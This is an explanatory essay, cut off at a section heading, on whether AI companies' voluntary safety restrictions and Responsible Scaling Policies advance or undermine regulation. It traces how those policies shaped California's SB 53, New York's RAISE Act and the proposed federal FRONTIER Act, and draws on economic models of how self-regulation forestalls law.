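# Do AI Companies' Safety Restrictions Advance or Undermine Regulation?

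## What is being restricted, and what the dispute is about

AI companies set limits on their own products. They train chatbots to refuse certain requests, forbid certain uses by contract, hold some models back from the public, and publish policies on what would make them stop. A safety restriction is any such limit on what a model will do, who may use it, or whether the company releases it. Most political attention goes to restrictions on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google are among the companies that build them.

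Companies imposed many of these limits before any law required them, and people who want AI regulated disagree about the political effect. Some think these voluntary limits make a good law more likely, while others think they make it less likely or weaker. Both are predictions about how legislators, officials and voters react, so evidence can bear on them.

### Kinds of restriction

A safeguard is a technical restriction that a developer builds into or around a model. The most familiar is the trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Another is the classifier, a separate program that scans the request or the draft reply and blocks it if it looks like, for example, working code for a computer worm. Users look for ways around both, and an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block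 is called a jailbreak.

A usage policy restricts what the customer may do with a model but doesn't change the model itself. For example, a developer might sell a model to a police force on condition that the force does not use it to monitor political protesters, even though the model could still do so.

In a restricted release, a developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, the developer can let banks and power companies use it first, so they can patch their systems before attackers get the same tool.

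Company safety frameworks sit above all of these. A framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what protections those capabilities require. Anthropic published its first, which it calls a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, says an RSP should specify which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe, what protections are necessary, how the developer will test, what it will do if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check. The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment. In METR's example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must be able to stop users from getting that help and must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.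 If it cannot stop users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it should stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists seven companies that had published frameworks or updates as of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati firm G42. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the public cannot rely on OpenAI's framework to avoid harm.

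### Kinds of government action

"Regulation" can mean several things, and a restriction may affect one of them and leave the others alone.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Codification is when a legislature turns a practice that companies already follow into a legal duty.

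An executive order directs executive branch agencies and may place few demands on companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. An executive order can also be used against regulation. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that Trump signed one in December 2025 to counter state AI laws.

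Export controls limit who abroad may receive a technology, and officials can apply them quickly and privately. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) recounts how a Commerce Department letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the model offline within days of its launch. Procurement terms are the conditions a government sets as a buyer. An agency might, for example, refuse to buy any model whose developer has no outside auditor. One commentator in CPO Magazine wrote that voluntary frameworks "gain teeth when procurement, audits, insurers, customers and regulators start expecting them."

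Some agreements rest on voluntary commitments, which are promises to a government or the public that no law enforces. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January.

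The June scheme is voluntary, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that it could be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

### The case that restrictions advance regulation

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier AI has to specify which tests developers must run, which results should concern them, and what they must do next. If nobody has tried this, legislators have to guess, and opponents can call the bill unworkable. A company policy gives legislators a first draft and some evidence that a firm can operate under it. Wildeford compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and the government later based its rules on them. He expects AI safety practices to develop similarly, from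 one company's policy to joint promises to industry practice, and finally to law where firms ignore the practice or it proves too weak. He adds that even without a new statute, courts judging negligence look at what comparable companies do, so a common precaution can become the standard by which they judge other firms.

METR credits Christiano with much of the design of RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argues that voluntary policies are no substitute for law, but he expects them to help bring law about. He thinks they will do this by giving officials information about existing practice, building up the procedures a regulator would need, and legitimising the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. He writes that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made regulation harder.

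Restrictions may also work as evidence. A company that declines to sell a product gives up revenue, which makes its claim that the product is dangerous more believable than the same claim in a speech. Restrictions may also create allies for regulation, because a firm at a disadvantage from paying for precautions its rivals skip has a commercial reason to want a law that binds all of them. Anthropic even drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

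### The case that they undermine it

Legislators have limited time, so they give lower priority to a problem that seems to be under control. Neil Malhotra, a political economist writing for Stanford GSB (2019), explains self-regulation partly in these terms. He says firms may try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested this idea on environmental policy in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They found that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. The title uses "preempt" for what is better called forestalling, in which voluntary restraint lowers the demand for law so that a rule is dropped, delayed or weakened. In American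 AI politics, "federal preemption" instead refers to a federal rule that overrides state laws.

Critics of RSPs made the reassurance argument almost as soon as the policies appeared. OMFIF (2023) published the complaint that RSPs let companies keep racing as long as they commit to running tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* makes the milder objection that RSPs are useful, but advocates who devote most of their political energy to them have less left for legislation.

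Restrictions could undermine regulation by provoking a backlash. A restriction imposes a private company's judgement on its customers, including governments. The Pentagon's dispute with a supplier over its terms centred on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, two issues that Dean Ball discussed with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion. Officials who resent limits on how they use a tool they have bought may come to see AI safety as a cover for corporate power, and then oppose rules they might otherwise have accepted.

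The last argument on this side is that safeguards can undermine regulation by succeeding. Legislatures often act after something has gone wrong. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI safeguard that works prevents the equivalent "warning shot", a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that could persuade the public or officials to act.

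### The case for weak safeguards

A third claim is that weak or disputed safeguards do more than strong ones to bring about legislation. When a safeguard fails publicly, reformers can cite the incident against anyone who says that companies can regulate themselves. Broken promises can have a similar effect, because the gap between what a company pledged and what it did is easy to explain to voters. For example, a September 2026 coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited a summer of incidents with AI agents and whistleblower accounts, and concluded that the companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

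One can accept this political claim without wanting safeguards to fail. Wildeford points out that the dam example is a poor guide if the first big AI failure is too large to learn from. The claim also holds only if somebody notices the weakness, a condition its supporters tend to leave unstated. The programmes in the environmental experiments were modest but still reassured people. So a weak safeguard may be the worst case for regulation if nobody has tested it in public, but the best after an embarrassing jailbreak.

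### Three effects to keep apart

A restriction can affect whether a legislature adopts a rule, how strict the rule is, and what it targets, and it can affect each of these differently. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "regulation" as a single quantity that goes up or down.

In an invented example, a bill would require government testers to examine every frontier model before release and let them block the dangerous ones. It has a 20 percent chance of passing and would stop eight in ten dangerous releases. Then the largest developers announce that they will test their own models for help with biological weapons and publish a summary. The bill's sponsors rewrite it to require exactly that, and the developers drop their opposition. The chance of passage rises to 70 percent, but the new version would stop only two in ten dangerous releases. Although the restriction has more than tripled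 the chance of a law, the expected number of dangerous releases stopped (the chance of passage times the number the law would stop) falls from 1.6 to 1.4 out of ten. If the weaker version could stop three in ten, the expected number would rise to 2.1. The new version also covers only biological weapons, whereas the government testers could have examined hacking too.

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a 2023 critique, predicted something like this. It said companies would push for the weak version of their policies and policymakers would accept it, because the difference between the weak and strong versions lies in technical detail and the weak one appears to involve no trade-off between safety and progress. A commenter on Christiano's post went further, saying that RSPs support regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they regulate.

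The proposals before Congress in late 2026 differ substantially, but a person who asks only whether restrictions "lead to regulation" would have to count the passage of any of them as the same result. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, one of which, the MONITOR Act, would instead require approval before any advanced model's release. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, while none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws. None of these proposals was law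 in early December.

Regulation can also become less strict for reasons unrelated to company restraint. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that getting the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto might mean diluting a bill until it does little.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If a company restricts a model and a law follows, much else will have happened in between. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that month alone, Democrats won both houses of Congress, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was caught up in a scandal, legislators pressed for tighter controls on chip exports, and House members launched a caucus on AI safety. Voters also had their own reasons for wanting action. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*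 (2026) lists data centres, jobs and civil rights alongside the safety of frontier models, and counts more than 40 ballot measures that restricted data centres. These events and concerns will be part of the background to any AI law that passes in 2027.

The timing does not settle much either. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order* that the June executive order followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. A security executive in CPO Magazine went further and credited Anthropic's Mythos model with speeding up the administration's return to checking models before release. But when a developer limits access to a model because of what it can do, officials learn of the ability and the limit together, so either could have prompted them to act.

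Companies restrict themselves partly because they expect law, which makes the effect of their restrictions harder to judge. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. With the regulator present, the firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, while activists start and prolong boycotts to make those rules more likely. If AI companies behave this way, simply counting how often laws follow restrictions will mislead. Suppose firms restrict themselves only when a law is 80 percent likely, and doing so lowers the chance to 60 percent. When a law is 10 percent likely, they do nothing. An observer would find that laws follow restrictions 60 percent of the time and inaction 10 percent of the time, and would conclude that restrictions promote law, even though each one made law less likely.

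Nobody can observe what would have happened without RSPs, and the two camps compare them with different alternatives. Christiano says he has advocated for RSPs mostly in settings where the most likely alternative was less action. His critics compare the same policies with a binding law or a halt to scaling. Two people could therefore agree on everything an RSP does and still disagree about whether it helped.

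Experiments avoid part of this problem. Researchers who decide at random which participants read about a voluntary programme know that reading about it caused any difference in the answers. But they measure support for a rule, which doesn't show whether Congress would vote for it. Documents help answer a narrower question, whether company practice influenced what the rules require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. This is good evidence that company practice influenced the requirements, but much weaker evidence that the rules would not exist without it. The same is true of what officials say about their own reasons. The White House's *Biden-Harris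 Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) stated that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "built on" promises from 15 companies. That doesn't show whether Biden would have signed a stricter order, or none, if the companies had promised nothing.

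## How company safety rules become law

The influence of company safety rules on law is easier to trace than their other effects, because legislators publish their drafts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring large developers to publish a policy of this kind, and the EU expected one from companies that signed its code of practice. A bill in Congress would have extended the requirement to the whole country. But these rules mostly require a company to have a policy and follow it, and let the company decide how strict the policy is.

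### What the designers expected

Anthropic's first RSP arranged its if-then commitments in levels. Once a model's abilities became dangerous enough, the company would have to move from ASL-2 ("AI Safety Level 2") protections to stricter ASL-3 protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The policy left the higher levels mostly undefined. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies and these would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

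Christiano expected such policies to help bring about regulation, even though some companies won't adopt them, nobody will oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to volunteer. A good policy names the test results that would make a company stop and the protections that would let it continue. Officials and other outsiders can then ask whether a threshold is too high, which is hard to ask about a promise to be careful. Critics who find a gap can press the company to close it, or cite it as a reason for the law to require more than the policy does. Once developers have said publicly that they may have to stop, a legislator who proposes to make them stop sounds less extreme.

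Christiano's support for RSPs came with "significant reservations" and depended partly on a political forecast. He wrote that he was not an expert in policy, but had the impression that people with more expertise broadly agreed with him.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, hoped that company policies would serve as a testbed for regulation. A legislature would find it easier to require a precaution that many developers had already adopted, or at least agreed was important. If politicians wanted badly enough to reduce the risk, the law would go further than existing practice, but otherwise existing practice might be the most that anyone could get. This can work even if companies don't keep their promises forever, because a legislature can copy a precaution from a company that later abandons it.

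The commenter who accused RSPs of supporting regulatory capture thought this kind of success would make things worse. Anthropic had said its policy covered large-scale catastrophes that a model directly causes. If governments adopted the same framework, the commenter argued, they would ignore more established ways of managing risk, neglect harms that were already growing, and create a false sense of safety. The American laws did end up similarly narrow. But it's hard to blame the companies for all of that, because an earlier California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed also focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage.

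### From one company to many

OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. That is plausible, but governments were also asking for such policies. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

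At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. As written, this was close to the full if-then commitment. But each company chose its own thresholds, no government could penalise a company for breaking these promises, and some signatories had published nothing by the deadline.

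The Seoul commitments probably still helped later legislation. In 2023, a bill requiring safety frameworks would have imposed one company's idea on all its competitors, but after Seoul a legislator could point out that most of them had already agreed to it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill came from the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, rather than from AI developers. A few months before it passed, a panel of experts that Newsom had convened also recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which followed soon after, likewise requires large developers to publish their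 safety protocols and report incidents.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other means that it meets the obligation.

Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform all three sets of rules. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, so shared wording is better evidence. A digest of SB 53 on CalMatters describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill now before Congress, uses almost the same phrase. The office of its Democratic sponsor, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explained in *Frequently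 Asked Questions* (2026) that an earlier draft would raise leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. The state laws took fewer exact words from the company policies, but they cover much the same topics: thresholds, tests, protections, security and internal governance.

### One clause before and after

The rules on protecting model weights make a good comparison, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic set a security target for ASL-3 models. Non-state actors should be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and advanced attackers such as states should not be able to steal them without significant expense. The policy also required Anthropic to stop scaling if its protections fell behind.

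SB 53 also covers the security of model weights. It requires a developer to publish a framework that, in the wording of GovBuddy's *SB 53*, "describes how" it approaches a list of topics, including how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. But the law doesn't specify which attackers the developer must keep out, what level of capability requires stronger security, or what happens if the security isn't good enough. A developer could satisfy this clause by promising in its framework to keep out only amateur hackers, and then doing so.

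The law did add constraints that a company cannot easily impose on itself. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish, and BillTrack50 puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and explain the change. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who report dangers are legally protected from retaliation. Under the original RSP, Anthropic could change its commitments with only its board's approval and a public notice, and an outsider who thought the company had broken one had nowhere to complain.

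Legal penalties could also make companies promise less, because a developer that can be fined for breaking any published commitment has a reason to publish only those it is sure to keep. Anthropic now addresses the legal requirements through documents that include a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", while its RSP sets goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company gives other reasons for loosening the RSP, and fines of this size would hardly affect it. Still, the policy that inspired the law can now be separate from the document that satisfies it, so a company can weaken the policy without breaking the commitments in its compliance document.

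### Where the copying stopped

Looking back on this hope in early 2026, Karnofsky thought that a requirement to have something like an RSP made up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause under certain conditions. He argued that regulation can much more easily require what developers already do than what nobody yet does, because the officials involved care enormously about whether a precaution is feasible without slowing the industry. He thought this might change with the political climate.

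Karnofsky is not a neutral source, because he had just led the revision that removed Anthropic's implied commitment to pause, and his account of the politics makes that decision look better. His account can be checked against the laws and bills.

| Measure | What it adds to publishing a framework | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, yearly audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
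| EU Code of Practice | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | In use since 2025, voluntary to sign |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports, fines, a state oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Law, with audits from 2028 |
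| Utah HB 286 | Incident reports, child protection plans, whistleblower lawsuits | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Outside judgement of whether a framework is adequate, emergency suspension | In committee, with a redraft under way |

SB 1047 is the best evidence for his view. When California's legislature passed it in 2024, several companies already had safety frameworks, and the bill's requirement for a written safety protocol added little to them. Its other requirements went well beyond existing practice. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and would eventually have required annual outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations. OpenAI, Google, Meta,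 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, without the shutdown requirement, the release ban or the audits. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes this as a strategic shift after critics had attacked the first bill's "heavy-handed mandates".

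Newsom explained the veto differently. He objected that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 also picks out the largest models, so this objection can't have been decisive on its own. By the time of SB 53, the expert panel had reported, more companies had published frameworks, and the new bill asked for less. The last of these changes fits Karnofsky's explanation best, though two bills aren't enough to separate the effects of the three.

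New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law, without the ban.

One practical reason legislators found so little to copy from the stricter half of the company policies is that much of it had not worked as planned. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments to act. In biology, however, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. The protections required at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve.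 Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A legislature that copied these clauses would have created rules that nobody knew how to apply or, in some cases, how to obey.

Europe is a partial exception. Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take further measures, which can include withholding it. This commitment amounts to a conditional pause in a document with some legal force. It resembles the promise companies made at Seoul and has the same weakness, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the regulator can challenge a poor framework, which no one could do under the Seoul commitments.

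Illinois also went further than Karnofsky's explanation suggests. Its bill requires every large developer to undergo independent audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The industry had not settled on this practice when the bill passed in spring 2026. Anthropic's revised policy called for outside review only in certain circumstances, and the company was still piloting such reviews in February.

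A bill can copy existing practice and still fail, as HB 286 did in Utah. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which they already had to do in California, and would have added some duties to protect children. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but died after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The administration seems to have objected to states regulating AI at all, which industry precedent doesn't address. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the bill back in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

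Whether a safety rule becomes law seems to depend more on how much it burdens companies than on whether they already follow it. California enacted fines, mandatory incident reports to the state and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which went beyond company practice. The legislatures of both California and New York also passed a ban on dangerous releases, but Newsom vetoed it and Hochul negotiated it away. Reporting an incident takes staff time and causes a developer some embarrassment, whereas a ban can keep its product off the market. An existing practice helps mainly by showing that companies can bear the burden. On that reading, companies could make more demanding rules politically possible by actually carrying out expensive precautions.

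### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious American attempt to go further began as a compromise over state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that would override state rules. Trahan agreed, and according to LawAI, she wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had motivated her. The two released a 269-page draft in June 2026, shortly after Illinois passed its bill, then split it into 11 bills. They introduced the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

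Its duties increase with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. A company that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check each year that it has done so. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the protections are good enough.

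That last duty goes beyond what SB 53 requires. An auditor could approve the developer that promised to keep out only amateur hackers if it kept that promise, but a verifier could find the promise itself inadequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation favours this arrangement. He argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law, so the requirements can change as models and best practices do.

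The bill's strictness would depend on the standard that verifiers apply. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a developer expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes easily. A verifier who doubted the benefits, or who thought some disasters were too large to trade against profits, might want a much stricter test, but the definition does not clearly provide one. The verifiers would also work for the companies they judge. The bill tries to limit this problem with independence rules and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers have stayed independent of the AI industry.

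The bill also relies on company practice by requiring each framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices, including those of industry. The expected standard therefore rises without a new statute if developers adopt better precautions, and it may fall if they all relax. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, which could stop the standard from falling or push it above what companies do. How much this matters would depend on who holds the job. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment in which the lawyer Charlie Bullock says Anthropic's own draft bill would leave the department almost no power to write such rules.

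The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This is the closest an American bill with sponsors from both parties has come to what Karnofsky said was missing, and he wrote before it existed. However, the bill reverses the burden of proof in the original RSP. Under an RSP, a developer that reaches a threshold has to stop unless it can show that its protections are adequate, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to show that the danger is present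 or impending. Anthropic describes cases where tests can't show a model to be either safe or dangerous. In those cases, an RSP would call for stronger protections, but the Secretary would struggle to justify an order.

The fiercest objection to the bill concerns its limits on state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Such limits could seriously weaken the codification argument, because Christiano and Karnofsky expected each round of practice and law to make the next one easier. Illinois could add audits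 to California's model only because no federal law prevented it. If a federal law copied today's practice and blocked states from improving on it, only Congress could continue that process, and Congress moves slowly.

Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes this as a federal floor. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a federal floor. He has a separate bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which was among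 the provisions lost when SB 1047 failed.

None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. By late November, Trahan had not released the text of her new version, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him once Democrats control the House, but the bill would then lose the bipartisan backing that made it unusual. It would also still need the signature of the president, whose White House opposed a much weaker bill in Utah.

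## How voluntary restraint can reduce the demand for law

Legislators took much of the wording for these laws from company practice, which may also have left fewer people willing to fight for stricter ones. Many industries have hoped for that effect, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) present an economic model of it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Their 1998 working paper of the same title quotes a technical director at the home appliance manufacturers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". It also cites six big Wall Street firms that agreed in 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to prevent legal restrictions.

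### When a campaign stops being worth it

People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find each other, agree on a demand and outlast the industry's lobbyists, all of which takes time and money. Firms can forestall the law by restraining themselves enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a hypothetical industry causes 100 units of harm. A law would remove 80 of them, and campaigning for it would cost the public the equivalent of 50, leaving a net gain of 30. Before anyone campaigns, the firms voluntarily remove 31. The law would now remove only another 49, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gains 31, slightly more than the 30 it would have gained by winning the law, but 69 units of harm remain instead of 20.

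The firms did much less than the law would have required. To forestall it, they only had to remove more than 80 minus the cost of the campaign, which is 30 when the campaign costs 50. A scandal can quickly lower that cost, because voters have then heard of the problem and legislators are already looking for a bill. If the cost falls to 10, the firms must remove more than 70.

| Cost of campaigning | Voluntary removal needed to forestall the law | Harm left if firms do just enough (the law would leave 20) |
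|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 100 |
| 50 | Just over 30 | Just under 70 |
| 25 | Just over 55 | Just under 45 |
| 10 | Just over 70 | Just under 30 |

Maxwell and colleagues use a fuller model with three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they can't reverse that choice. Consumers then see the cut and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, which leads to a compulsory cut on top of the voluntary one. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. A voluntary cut makes consumers lobby less, because further cuts are worth less to people who already have cleaner air. It also makes firms lobby harder, because they have already made the cheap cuts and the next ones will cost more.

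The fuller model also explains why firms sometimes volunteer nothing. In the invented example, the law brings the total removed to 80 units whatever the firms have already done. In Maxwell and colleagues' main case, each unit of voluntary cleanup reduces the compulsory part by less than one unit, so firms that volunteer and then lose the political fight end up removing more than if they had volunteered nothing. Suppose each voluntary unit takes 0.9 off the compulsory part, and campaigning costs only 5. To keep the public from campaigning, the firms would have to remove more than 83 units. If they had done nothing, the law would have required only 80, so they would do better to wait for it, leaving aside lobbying costs.

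Firms can forestall a law more easily if they act together. When they act separately, each would like the others to pay for the restraint that keeps regulation away, so they will forestall a law over a narrower range of campaign costs. A joint pledge organised by a trade association or the government deals with this problem.

Maxwell and colleagues find that forestalling leaves both sides better off under these conditions. Firms would not restrain themselves unless they gained. Consumers gain because they could have fought for the law from a stronger starting position and chose not to. This result challenges critics of voluntary pledges, but it depends on the restraint being real, permanent and visible. It also assumes that all consumers are identical. In the invented example, someone who would never have joined the campaign gets 31 units of protection instead of 80 and saves nothing in return.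 Most people never campaign, so most of the public could lose from forestalling even if the potential campaigners gain. Maxwell and colleagues also note that lobbying already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary restraint can move the outcome further from the best one.

Their evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Releases fell by 40 percent, although the government did not regulate these chemicals. Factories released less per dollar of goods shipped in states where two large conservation groups had more members per capita. Pollution might affect who joins such groups, so the study used membership levels predicted from characteristics like education and voting. The pattern supports the claim that firms clean up when they expect a law, but it doesn't show that the cleanup prevented one. Firms may also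 have been reacting to embarrassment. In 1989 the government began publishing figures on factories' releases, and the firms whose share prices fell most in response later cut their emissions more than their competitors.

Publishing those figures also made campaigning easier, since activists no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting. If the model is right, a law that mostly requires disclosure, like California's SB 53, makes the next campaign easier, so companies have to do more to avoid further rules.

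### When officials wait

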